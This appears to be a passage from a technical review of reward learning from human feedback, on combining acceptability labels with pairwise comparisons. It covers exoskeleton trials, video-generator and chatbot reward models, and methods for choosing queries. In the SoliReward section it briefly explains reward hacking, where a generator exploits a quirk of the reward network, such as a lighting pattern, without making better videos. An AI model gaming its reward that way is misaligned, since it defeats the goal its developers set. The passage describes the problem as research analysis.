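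Goldberger and Rudi's simulations are consistent with this. In one test, half of the simulated people had thresholds half a standard deviation above the assumed one, and the other half had thresholds the same distance below it. Each evaluation came from a different person, so strictness was unrelated to the item being judged. There was no clear change in how much value the algorithm lost by choosing the wrong items. When everyone's threshold was lower than assumed, that loss rose by 27% with 80 items and 22% with 160. These tests measured how well the algorithm selected the best items, so they don't show how much either kind of threshold error would distort a zero point.

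A better model gives each person a separate threshold, c_j. Katoch and colleagues do this for language models that act as judges, using one term for the judge's severity and another for the prompt's difficulty. Their published estimates cover other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, but not how much severity varied between judges.

Separate thresholds don't help if Eva's clips and Tom's clips have nothing in common, because we can't tell from the labels whether Eva is strict or her clips are worse. Eva and Tom need to label some of the same clips, or somebody needs to compare her clips with his. Comparisons help because a person's threshold cancels out of R(A) − R(B).

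With labels alone, finding a full ranking can take many people. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies an idealised case in which everyone agrees about the items' values but each person has a random threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two clips differ in value by 0.1, only one person in ten has a threshold between them and so labels them differently. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* also shows that using k grades instead of two reduces the minimum number of people by a factor of k − 1. The model has no noise or disagreement about values, and either would probably make the task harder.

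One person's labels from different days may also need separate acceptability thresholds. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that rating scales can differ substantially between people, and from day to day for the same person, even after careful training.

People also differ in how large a gap they need between two behaviours before they choose one. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a way to divide people into groups, each with its own rewards and cutoffs for "no preference". A person with a wide "no preference" range would answer more follow-up questions than others, so an acceptability threshold pooled across people would reflect her standards more than theirs. The paper doesn't deal with acceptability, but each group could also have its own acceptability threshold.

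Once the algorithm has a threshold for each person, somebody still has to decide whose standard to apply. More labels won't settle this, because it is a decision about how to treat the people who disagree. If thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a delivery that scores exactly the average threshold will be unacceptable to half the people. It would have to score about 1.3 points higher to be acceptable to 90% of them.

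### Labels that come only from undecided pairs

The follow-up produces no labels for pairs with a winner. Whether this distorts the threshold depends on why people are undecided. If both the chance of being undecided and the labels depend only on the returns, the probability of an undecided reply followed by its labels is

P(undecided | R(A), R(B)) × P(labels | R(A), R(B))

The first factor is the probability that the person can't choose, which the joint model includes only if it has a formula for undecided answers. The second factor is the label part of the joint model, which has two terms if people can accept one clip without the other and one term if they have only two buttons.

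Suppose the clips' returns follow a standard normal distribution, the true threshold is 0 and α = 1. If a person is undecided only when both clips are below 0, she accepts about 32% of the clips she labels. An algorithm that treats these clips as a random sample would estimate the threshold at about 0.9 to fit her low acceptance rate. It would then reject many deliveries that she would accept. If it modelled her as undecided only when both clips are bad, it would lower its estimate of those clips' returns and leave its threshold estimate unchanged.

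Selection is much less of a problem if she is undecided only because two returns are close together. For independent, normally distributed returns, the difference between two clips' returns carries no information about their average. Close pairs are therefore no better or worse than other pairs on average, and the labels stay centred on the right level.

Real people probably include both types, since McElfresh and colleagues found that no single explanation of indecision fitted most participants in their kidney study. A single tie formula would therefore give the wrong first factor for many people.

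The second factor can also be wrong. Suppose a person often hesitates when a fast delivery includes a spill, and then rejects it because of the spill. Clips with the same return in decided pairs may have no spills, so she would accept more of them. Asking about acceptability after a random tenth of decided pairs, as suggested earlier, would reveal this difference. If she accepts clips from decided and undecided pairs at different rates when their estimated returns are the same, one reward and one threshold can't describe her answers.

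These extra labels also help estimate what share of all deliveries is acceptable. With 20 undecided pairs and 80 decided ones, labelling both clips in a random tenth of the decided pairs gives 16 labels. Each of these labels should count ten times in the estimate because it represents ten clips, while each of the 40 labels from undecided pairs counts once.

Rho and Lee, citing a 1977 result by Manski and Lerman, warn against removing labels to make acceptable and unacceptable equally common when there is an outside option. Suppose people choose A in 40% of cases, B in 40% and "neither" in 20%, and someone resamples the data so that each makes up a third. Every reward then falls by log 2 ≈ 0.69. The ranking stays the same, but a response with a true reward of +0.5 falls to −0.19 and looks unacceptable.

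### Choosing the weight

Li and colleagues expect grades to be noisier than comparisons, because the wearer must remember all the earlier walking patterns to grade consistently, while a comparison involves only two. Noisier labels should influence the rewards less, and a smaller α achieves this automatically if people's judgements vary around the threshold. Near the threshold, a label carries about α² times as much information about R − c as a close comparison carries about R(A) − R(B).

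Goldberger and Rudi assume in their main simulations that ratings are correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. In the joint model, this corresponds to an α of about 0.72, so a rating near the threshold is worth about half as much as a close comparison. An algorithm that estimated α from the data and then reduced w because the labels were noisy would count the noise twice.

A lower w makes more sense when the labels aren't independent. If a person clicks "both acceptable" without judging the two clips separately, the two labels reflect only one judgement. Setting w = 0.5 counts the pair once.

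Careless answers need a different correction. Suppose a tired person calls a broken cup acceptable, and the clip is 6 points below the threshold. With α = 1, the joint model gives this answer a probability of 0.25%, so the label pulls the clip's reward upwards with nearly the greatest possible force, about 1. If the model allows a 10% chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did for comparisons, the probability becomes

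0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0025 ≈ 5%

The pull on the reward then falls to about 0.04. A smaller w would also reduce this pull, but would weaken the effect of the careful labels by the same proportion.

The algorithm can't choose w by maximising the log-likelihood, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the total is always highest when w = 0 and the labels drop out. Katoch and colleagues note that the choice of weight matters but use equal weights in their experiments. A practical alternative is to hold back some answers, fit the model with several values of w, and choose the value that best predicts them. The held-back answers should include labels as well as comparisons, because a model could predict every comparison correctly and still have the threshold in the wrong place.

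## Experiments that combine absolute and comparative labels

To test the joint model directly, researchers would fit the same person's answers three times, using the comparisons alone, the acceptability labels alone, and both together. Researchers have combined the two kinds of label for exoskeletons, chatbots and video generators, but few also ran versions that used only one kind. Some also used simulated people. As a result, we know more about how to build such a system than about how much the absolute labels improve it.

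### Grading and comparing exoskeleton settings

Li and colleagues, whose method learns which walking patterns suit the wearer of an exoskeleton, tested it on three people without disabilities. Each person tried 40 patterns and gave each one a grade:

- Very bad: it feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it.
- Bad: the wearer dislikes it but feels safe.
- Neutral: the wearer would try it again.
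- Good: the wearer would walk this way for a long time.

The algorithm fitted one reward to these grades and to the wearer's optional comparisons with the previous pattern, with a separate noise setting for each type of label.

It also used the grades to avoid unpleasant patterns. For each candidate it had an estimated reward and a standard deviation s, and it considered the candidate only if

estimated reward + λs > b₁

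where b₁ is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". In the human trials λ was 0.45, which gives uncertain patterns the benefit of the doubt. A pattern with an estimate 0.2 below the boundary stays in play if s is 0.5, because 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, but drops out if s is 0.4. An algorithm with only comparisons couldn't apply this rule, since its reward scale has no boundary to stay above.

In simulations, lowering λ made the algorithm try fewer very bad patterns. With λ = −0.45, which requires an estimate clearly above the boundary, it predicted answers about the remaining patterns roughly as well as a version that could try any pattern. Avoiding bad behaviour therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, at least with simulated wearers and a stricter setting than the one used with real wearers.

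After 30 patterns, less than 2% of the 1,750 available, the algorithm predicted each person's grades for ten new ones. Most predictions were within one grade of the actual answer. This is easy to achieve, because always predicting "neutral" would be within one grade whenever the wearer said "bad", "neutral" or "good", and the researchers had left out patterns they expected to be very bad. Li and colleagues didn't fit the grades or the comparisons alone, so the trial shows that combining them is workable, but not that it works better than using either alone.

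Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, collected many more answers per person. Nine healthy adults took part. Six used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, including three who used both. The ankle group tested 101 settings of the motor's strength and timing at each of three walking speeds. They rated each setting unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable for continued walking, and compared it with the previous one, with ties allowed. The elbow group judged whether the assistance helped them lift a weight, in 26 trials under each of five conditions.

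The algorithm converts the ratings into comparisons. If a person calls setting A acceptable and setting B ambiguous, the algorithm records that A beats B. Two settings with the same rating produce no comparison, so two acceptable settings don't count as a tie. The algorithm gives each rating a total weight of 0.5, split among all the comparisons it generates, and gives each direct comparison a weight of 1.

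This weighting would prevent the overconfidence described earlier, where 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable clips implied 400 orderings. Each of the 40 labels would spread its weight of 0.5 over 20 orderings. Each ordering would get 0.025 from each of its two clips, so the 400 orderings together would count as much as 20 direct comparisons.

However, the conversion discards the zero point. Baek and colleagues compare only settings that a person tried under the same condition. If she accepts every setting at a slow speed and none at a fast one, the ratings produce no comparisons, even though they show which speed is the problem. The conversion also ranks "ambiguous" between the other two judgements. Participants used it when neither of the others was clear, so it could mean "middling" or "I don't know", but the algorithm always treats it as "middling".

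The main result is that sharing answers between similar conditions improved the estimated rewards when there were five trials per condition. Their correlation with the estimates of a model fitted to all of a person's answers rose from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Both versions used ratings and comparisons, so the gain came from the sharing and does not measure the value of combining labels. The target was a model's estimate because nobody knows a wearer's true reward.

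Baek and colleagues also tested their method on real answers by predicting comparisons that the algorithm had not seen. After five trials per condition, the average loss was 0.810 for the ankle and 1.006 for the elbow, compared with 1.099 for guessing equally among the three replies. The model thus gave the actual reply a typical probability of 44% for the ankle and 37% for the elbow, compared with 33% for guessing. A few answers of both kinds helped somewhat for the ankle and very little for the elbow.

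### Ties between good videos

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) started with only absolute labels. People watched AI-generated videos one at a time and marked each "pass" or "fail" on whether the subjects looked deformed, whether the motion obeyed physics, and whether the video matched its prompt. They labelled 250,000 videos for training and 50,000 for testing.

The algorithm then built its own comparisons by pairing a passing video with a failing one, often from a different prompt, and recording the passing video as the winner. The researchers used 350,000 such pairs. These comparisons place passing videos above failing ones but do not constrain how passing videos score relative to each other. The reward network might give an unusually high score to good videos with a certain kind of lighting, and a generator trained on this score would learn to produce that lighting instead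 of better videos, a problem called *reward hacking*.

Lian and colleagues added 150,000 pairs of passing videos with half-and-half labels, which train the network to give both videos similar scores. They didn't do the same with failing videos, where a tie could teach the network that, for example, a slightly bent finger is as serious a fault as a melting face.

They tested this choice by training three reward networks and fine-tuning the same video generator with each. They scored the results with two automatic measures, a benchmark of how realistic the people in the videos look and another reward model that judges motion. Before fine-tuning, the generator scored 0.843 on the benchmark and −0.10 on the motion measure.

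| Pairs used for the reward network | Accuracy on human labels | Realism of people | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass against fail, ties between passes, ties between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Pass against fail, ties between passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The version in the last row does better than the one with both kinds of tie. This could be because it leaves out ties between failing videos or because it uses a different loss, with half-and-half labels instead of a separate probability for ties.

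Another reason for doubt is that the version with ties between failing videos had a slightly better anatomy score (0.925 against 0.916). Its score should have been worse if those ties had taught the network to overlook deformity. The version without those ties won because its people kept their identity (0.860 against 0.792) and clothes (0.923 against 0.892) more consistently. Lian and colleagues have a sound argument against tying two failures, but this experiment does little to confirm it.

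The evidence for labelling two good videos as tied is stronger. Adding these ties also raised the realism score with a simpler reward network, from 0.867 to 0.886, so the gain doesn't depend on one design. The researchers give no margins of error for either comparison.

### Should the two replies have different effects?

The joint model treats the follow-up answers "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable" symmetrically. The argument in *SoliReward* is a reason to treat them differently if the algorithm also adds a tie between the two behaviours.

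Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether two passing items can still differ in quality. If they can't, a tie between two acceptable clips makes sense. For example, if "acceptable" means that no coffee reached the floor, two clean deliveries are equal by that standard. But if it means "reasonably quick", deliveries of 12 and 18 seconds may both pass, and a tie would hide a difference that people care about.

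Two unacceptable clips can differ a great deal, as in the earlier example of the broken cup and the ruined laptop. Such differences matter early in training, when nearly everything the robot does is unacceptable. If the algorithm treats all failures as equally bad, the robot can't learn from the reward which ones are closer to acceptable behaviour.

But people judged each video in *SoliReward* separately, so two "fail" labels are no evidence that the faults are equally bad. A person who gets the follow-up question has already looked at both clips and named no winner. That is some evidence that the clips are close, though it is weak if she declined to choose because both were terrible.

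A cautious algorithm could therefore record "both unacceptable" as two absolute labels and add a tie only if the person also says the clips are about equally bad. It should never tie two unacceptable clips from different queries. For "both acceptable", it could add ties across queries when the standard is simple, such as no spills, and otherwise rely on the absolute labels.

### Adding the absolute labels to the loss

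Lian and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the joint model. They added a term to the comparison loss in which the chance of "pass" is σ(R), which is the acceptability formula with a threshold of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Loss | Accuracy | Average gap between pass and fail | Realism of people | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, with ties between passes | 78.5% | 3.72 | 0.900 | 0.33 |
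| The same, plus the pass/fail term | 78.3% | 2.97 | 0.883 | 0.12 |
| Pass/fail term only | 76.0% | 1.75 | not tested | not tested |

The combination predicted human labels about as well as the comparisons did, but produced a worse video generator. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence against the joint model in any of these experiments. Comparisons also trained a more accurate reward network than pass/fail labels did, even when the comparisons were made from those labels.

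Two features of the experiment make it a poor guide to the follow-up, though. First, the comparisons came from the same labels as the extra term, so that term added a threshold but no new human judgements. In a session with the follow-up, the labels describe pairs that the person couldn't rank, which the comparisons leave open. Second, the generator had no use for a threshold. Its training algorithm makes a group of videos and rewards each according to

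(score − group average) / group standard deviation

Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing here, so the experiment couldn't show what a zero point is worth.

Lian and colleagues blame the smaller gap between passing and failing videos for the worse generator. The gap can't be the whole explanation, because if every score in a group shrinks by a fifth, so does the standard deviation, and the rewards stay the same. The extra term must have changed the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group. It may have squeezed together the scores of videos far from the threshold, where σ(R) barely changes.

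### A zero point for chatbots

Some developers have used the joint loss to learn which chatbot answers are harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to say which of two answers was more harmful and to label each answer safe or unsafe. A *cost model*, C, scores harmfulness, so a higher number is worse. For each pair, its loss is

loss = − log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

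where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This is the joint model with a threshold of 0, a slope of 1, equal weights and the sign of the reward reversed. Two unsafe answers both move above zero, and the comparison still ranks them by severity. During training, the chatbot tries to be helpful while keeping its average cost below a limit. Unlike the video generator, it needs the zero point, because a limit on cost means nothing if somebody can add a constant to every score.

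The follow-up would collect less data of the same kinds. *Safe RLHF* collects labels alongside comparisons, whereas most clips in a session with the follow-up would have only one or the other.

Rho and Lee, who get their zero point from an outside option, note that people had already given such answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. That dataset includes the label "Neither response is valid", but its creators removed the pairs with that label before training.

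Rho and Lee simulated all of their own labels. The sentiment classifier scored two film-review continuations from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A program added random noise to both scores and to the outside option's score of 0, then picked the highest. The reward network learned from 10,000 of these choices.

The noise was large relative to the scores. For two continuations with the best possible score, the chance of rejecting both was still

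1 / (1 + e¹ + e¹) ≈ 16%

When both behaviours had the worst possible score, the program accepted one of them 42% of the time. A careful person would probably make such mistakes less often, so the learned threshold might be more accurate with human labels. But the program's noise followed exactly the formula that the network assumed, and real people's mistakes won't.

In the best-of-N test described earlier, lucky high scores led the trained network to approve 54% of the unacceptable winners at N = 32.

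To correct for this, Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. They set it using the scores of responses to hard prompts. Suppose 1 in 200 of these responses scores above zero. A batch of 16 is almost 16 times as likely as a single response to include such a score by luck, so the new threshold is the score that only about 1 in 3,200 responses reaches. In their experiment, the system generated 16 continuations and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and required a score above 0.748. If nothing passed, it gave no answer.

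| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and approved | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable but approved | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable but withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable and withheld | 177 | 336 |

False approvals fell by 70%, which is the result that Rho and Lee emphasise. The cost was that the system approved only 66% of the acceptable winners, down from 95%. For each bad continuation it stopped, it withheld about three good ones. That may be a good bargain for a medical chatbot that can pass the question to a doctor, and a bad one for a tool that suggests film reviews. (The totals don't fit the reported number of test prompts, as noted earlier, so the proportions are more trustworthy.)

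The same network can also save time by letting the system stop after the first 16 continuations if one of them looks acceptable. With the threshold at zero, this cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and left the rate of false approvals about the same.

Neither result measures what the outside option added. Both columns of the table use the same reward network, so the 70% reduction comes from raising the threshold. A fair test would also include a network trained on comparisons alone, with its cutoff chosen from a small set of labelled responses. That network would probably do poorly, since each prompt would have its own free constant, but Rho and Lee didn't try it.

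### Ratings and comparisons on simulated tasks

Researchers who work with simulated robots have mostly tested absolute labels as a replacement for comparisons. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also object that ties don't show how good the clips are, so they drop the comparison and have people rate every clip on a scale of two or more classes.

The method rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places the boundaries between classes to match the person's own proportions. If she calls 30 of 100 clips bad, the boundary goes between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns. With only "bad" and "good", the formula for the chance of each rating simplifies to

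P(good) = σ(k(R − b))

where R is the rescaled return, b is the boundary and k sets how noisy the ratings are. This is again the acceptability formula, with b as the threshold and k as the slope.

White and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise comparisons on two of the simulated walking tasks from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. With 1,000 queries on the two-legged robot, ratings did better than comparisons when the scale had five or six classes. With 2,000 queries on the four-legged robot, ratings did better with two or three classes, and finer scales did worse. Ratings also needed only one clip per query, while comparisons needed two.

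The simulated raters labelled each clip by applying fixed boundaries to its true return, without error. The experiment therefore shows that absolute labels contain enough information to train a robot, but it does not test the main risk, that a real person's standard can change.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, combined ratings with comparisons and four other kinds of simulated feedback, such as demonstrations and corrections. They trained a separate reward network on each kind and averaged the six predictions. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

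These mixed results are only weak evidence against the joint model. The average included four kinds of feedback besides ratings and comparisons, and separately trained networks can't correct each other's estimates as a shared reward can. The simulation also discarded comparisons in which the two returns were very close, so the pairs most likely to leave a person undecided never reached the algorithm.

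The unknown constant in each step's reward may also have contributed, because it affects behaviour only when episodes can end early. A Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, while all HalfCheetah episodes are the same length. Metz and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They also found that the correlation between a learned reward and the true one poorly predicted how well the resulting agent performed. Similarly, in *SoliReward*, two reward networks with almost the same accuracy produced noticeably different video generators. Choosing the weight of the acceptability labels by predicting held-back answers could therefore favour a reward that trains a worse robot. It would be safer to train a robot with each of the best few weights and have people judge the results.

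### How steady people's absolute labels are

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. *SoliReward* reports evidence to the contrary. Five people labelled some of the same videos in both formats, and any two of them agreed on 77% of the pass/fail labels but only 55% of the comparisons. Chance explains part of that gap, because two people who guess agree more often when there are fewer possible answers. But agreement was still higher for pass/fail labels (0.49) than for comparisons (0.35) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

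The difference probably comes from the question. People giving a score out of ten must each decide what a seven means, while the video labellers had written criteria for two outcomes. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier video project in which agreement on a multi-level scale was below 0.1 in one trial, and another in which people agreed on about 89% of the answers to a yes-or-no checklist. An acceptability question with a clear rule should produce agreement closer to that of the checklist.

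Ratings may also be easier for people to give. In a study with real users, White and colleagues found that participants considered rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing, and that robots again learned better from the ratings. A follow-up affects effort differently, because it adds a rating after the person has already tried and failed to choose.

Agreement between people doesn't show whether one person keeps to the same standard. The exoskeleton studies could have measured this but didn't. Li and colleagues name noisy grades as a limitation and propose a separate study of the noise. In their simulations, they set the noise in grades to five times the noise in comparisons. Baek and colleagues had a participant answer again whenever she preferred a setting that she had rated lower, and kept only the final answers. This made the data consistent, but the data no longer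 show how often ratings and comparisons conflict, which would be useful to know when designing a follow-up.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is a method for learning from scores that people give while they watch an agent. The same person scored near-identical behaviour differently at different times, so the method compares only scores from the same short stretch of the session. This removes the effect of slow changes in the person's standard, but it also removes the zero point, as the conversion in Baek and colleagues' method does.

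Such changes should affect an acceptability label less than a numerical score. Suppose the clips' returns are spread evenly over ten points and a person's threshold rises by half a point during the afternoon. If she were scoring every clip, all her scores could shift, but her acceptability labels change only for clips within that half point, about 5% of them. The follow-up loses some of this advantage if the robot improves until most of its deliveries are close to the threshold, because a small change in her standard then reverses many more labels.

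## Other questions to ask, and when to ask them

A program asks the acceptability follow-up after a person has watched two clips and failed to rank them. It could instead show her pairs she is more likely to be able to rank, or ask a different kind of question. These alternatives can provide information the follow-up doesn't, such as how much better one clip is or why, but few of them indicate whether a behaviour is good enough.

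### Picking pairs that people can rank

Suppose a robot can move at any speed up to 10 metres per second, and the algorithm has no information about which speed a person likes. Asking her to compare 4.9 with 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but she couldn't see the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to criticise *volume removal*, then a popular way to choose questions.

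Volume removal picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. With two possible answers, its score is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the algorithm's predicted chances of each answer. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both chances are 50%. That can happen because the algorithm doesn't know whether the person cares more about speed or cleanliness, although she knows and would answer at once. It can also happen because the clips are identical and anyone would have to guess. Volume removal gives both questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question by this measure, and say the method works in practice because the search usually settles on some other question.

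They replace it with *information gain*, which subtracts the person's uncertainty from the algorithm's:

information about the reward = H(answer) − average H(answer if the reward were known)

H is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability in bits. For two answers with chances p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90%. Identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the candidate reward functions make "A" certain and the other half make "B" certain, the question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If they make those answers only 90% likely, it scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

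Fifteen people tested the two methods on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and twelve tested them on a real robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

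However, information gain still leaves some undecided answers. When simulated people could answer "About Equal", they did so 6 to 9 times per run with information gain, compared with about 11 times with volume removal.

It may even lead the algorithm to pairs that real people can't rank. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a person is sure only that avoiding a spill is worth between 3 and 30 extra seconds. Some of the algorithm's candidate reward functions value a spill at 5 seconds and others at 20. The first group predicts that she will clearly prefer a fast delivery with a spill to a clean one that takes 10 seconds longer, and the second predicts the opposite, so the question scores close to 1 bit. But she can't answer it, because she has no exact exchange rate between spills and seconds. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

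### Learning which clips look alike

Hejna and Sadigh found that when an algorithm picks the pairs of clips on which its reward networks disagree most, the clips often look identical to people. Mu, Luan and colleagues explain in *S-EPOA* (2025) that the same error in the networks' estimates produces far more disagreement about close pairs. Suppose the estimates of the gap between two clips vary by 1 point either way. If the true gap is 0, the predicted chance of "A" ranges from 27% to 73%. If the true gap is 4, it ranges only from 95% to 99%.

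Their solution is to have the robot first learn a range of distinct movements, called *skills*, without any reward. The algorithm then takes the two clips in a pair from different skills and scores the pair as

(1 + difference between the skills' estimated returns) × (1 + disagreement between the networks)

after scaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The score favours pairs that are both easy to tell apart and informative.

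For a simulated teacher that could rank only clips from clearly different trajectories, this raised the share of pairs it could rank from 24% to 46% with a running two-legged robot, but only from 36% to 38% with a walking four-legged robot. In a small test where people gave 20 answers per run, their answers matched the true reward more often than with three rival methods. So the approach seems to help, but how much depends on how different the robot's skills look.

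*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, presents a method that also learns from undecided answers. It trains a network that assigns each clip a point in an abstract space. When a person ranks two clips, the training moves their points apart, and when she skips the pair, it moves them together. It also groups preferred clips from different pairs near each other, and rejected clips near each other. The algorithm then favours new pairs whose points are separated by distances at which people have usually been able to answer.

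With a simulated teacher, choosing only the distances with the clearest answers lowered the success rate at turning a dial from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too similar.

The researchers also had people judge clips of a simulated walking robot, with 100 questions in each of three runs. They compared CLARIFY with OPRL, which picks pairs by disagreement:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
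| Pairs that people could rank | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average return of the trained robot | 421 | 266 |

The difference in the first row is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 9 percentage points. The improvement in accuracy is more convincing. But people still couldn't choose between the two behaviours in more than a third of CLARIFY's pairs, so the program would often have reason to ask the acceptability follow-up.

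CLARIFY treats every skipped pair as two similar clips. If a person skips because one delivery is clean and the other is fast, training moves these very different clips closer together. The algorithm may then stop selecting pairs that test the trade-off between spills and speed, which it needs to learn. Asking the person why they skipped would prevent this mistake.

### Asking how much better

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık et al., 2021) replaces the choice between two clips with a slider. The more a person prefers clip A, the further she drags the slider towards A. If she drags it to 0.8 for one pair and 0.4 for another, the algorithm infers that the difference in return between the clips is twice as large for the first pair. If she drags it all the way to the end, the algorithm infers only that the difference is at least as large as the end represents.

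The slider had 21 positions, so one answer could carry up to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for a choice among "A", "B" and "About Equal". In practice it carries much less, because people don't place the slider precisely. Based on pilot tests, the researchers assumed a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is several positions.

In two experiments with 18 and 14 people, the robot's reward estimate predicted a person's later answers better when it was based on ten slider answers, which give more detail, than on ten three-way choices. But when people watched the behaviour the robot had learned, they rated the two versions about equally, and they found the three-way choice slightly easier.

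A slider doesn't help much when someone is torn between two clips. If she leaves it in the middle, the algorithm records equal returns, just as it would for a tie. The slider's position also can't show whether either clip is good enough.

A person may find it easier to say which of two differences is larger than to put a number on either. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, show people two pairs of trajectories and ask which pair is easier to compare. People then name a winner in that pair only. If someone picks the pair A and B over the pair C and D, and then prefers A, the algorithm can infer

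R(A) − R(B) > |R(C) − R(D)|

An ordinary comparison would show only that the left side is above zero. This *distinguishability query* also lets people skip a pair they can't rank, as long as they can rank the other, but they have to look at four clips to rank two. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, especially on classic control tasks in which the strength of a preference matters.

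The inference is safe only if a pair is easy to compare because its gap in return is large. Two clips that differ by a single spill may be easier to compare than two that differ in speed, smoothness and route, even if the second pair has the larger gap, and the inequality would then be wrong.

### Asking which features mattered

Someone who can't choose between a clean delivery and a fast one may still be able to compare them if the program asks about each feature separately. She can say that clip A is better for cleanliness and clip B for speed. Her answers show that she sees a difference between the clips, which an acceptability label can't show, but they don't show how much extra time she would accept to avoid a spill.

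Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested feature questions with pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell. They gave 36 people rules for scoring the mushrooms, then asked each person about 30 pairs. Twelve people only picked the better mushroom. Another twelve also compared the mushrooms on every feature. The last twelve also gave feature preferences and described in words which features were important.

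Comparing every feature took longer than picking a mushroom, and people found it more frustrating. The group that described the important features showed no significant increase in either time or frustration, and a reward function trained on their answers was more accurate than one trained on plain comparisons. With twelve people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. Participants also had a rule specifying which features mattered. A person undecided between two coffee deliveries has no such rule and may find her reasons much harder to describe.

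The method gets extra data from what people leave out. If someone mentions only colour and smell, the algorithm treats the other four features as irrelevant to her choice. It can then swap any combination of those features between the two mushrooms and keep the same winner, which creates up to 2⁴ − 1 = 15 new comparisons from one answer. Like the 400 orderings from acceptability labels, these comparisons aren't independent judgements, and they can also be wrong. A person might not mention speed because both deliveries took ten seconds, but that doesn't mean she would accept one that took ten minutes.

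### Telling people what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task. Someone showing it how to carry a mug may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and forget to keep the mug away from people. An earlier method by the same group identifies such neglected features from the demonstrations. The new method keeps what the robot learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about distance from people, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. Choosing questions by information gain then favours pairs of trajectories that differ in their distance from people, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about that distance.

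In simulations, this improved the robot's performance by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the usual method. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one scenario.

The program can also add an explanation of which feature the person should focus on. Twelve people tried both the old and new methods of selecting questions, each with and without this explanation. The new method and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced people's reported workload. However, the researchers specified which features the demonstrations had neglected. In everyday use, the program would have to infer this and would sometimes be wrong.

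Such an explanation could remove an undecided person's conflict by telling her to ignore one side of it. If she is told to look only at spills, she can easily choose between a clean delivery and a fast one, but her answer contains no information about the trade-off. Similarly, in simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

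### How long people take to answer

A program can record how long a person takes to choose without asking her anything more. People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists often describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for A or for B. If v is the average strength of the evidence for A and a is the distance to each boundary, then

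P(A) = σ(2av) and average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2av. With a = 1, people choose A 98% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. Using choices alone, it would take hundreds of answers to tell these gaps apart. But the average decision takes 31% less time with the larger gap, so response times can show how strong a preference is when everyone chooses the same clip.

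Decision times are less useful for undecided pairs. Both formulas depend only on the difference between the clips, so decision times can't show how good the clips are. A slow "I can't say" might come from someone weighing speed against spills. A quick one might come from someone who sees no difference or someone who has stopped paying attention.

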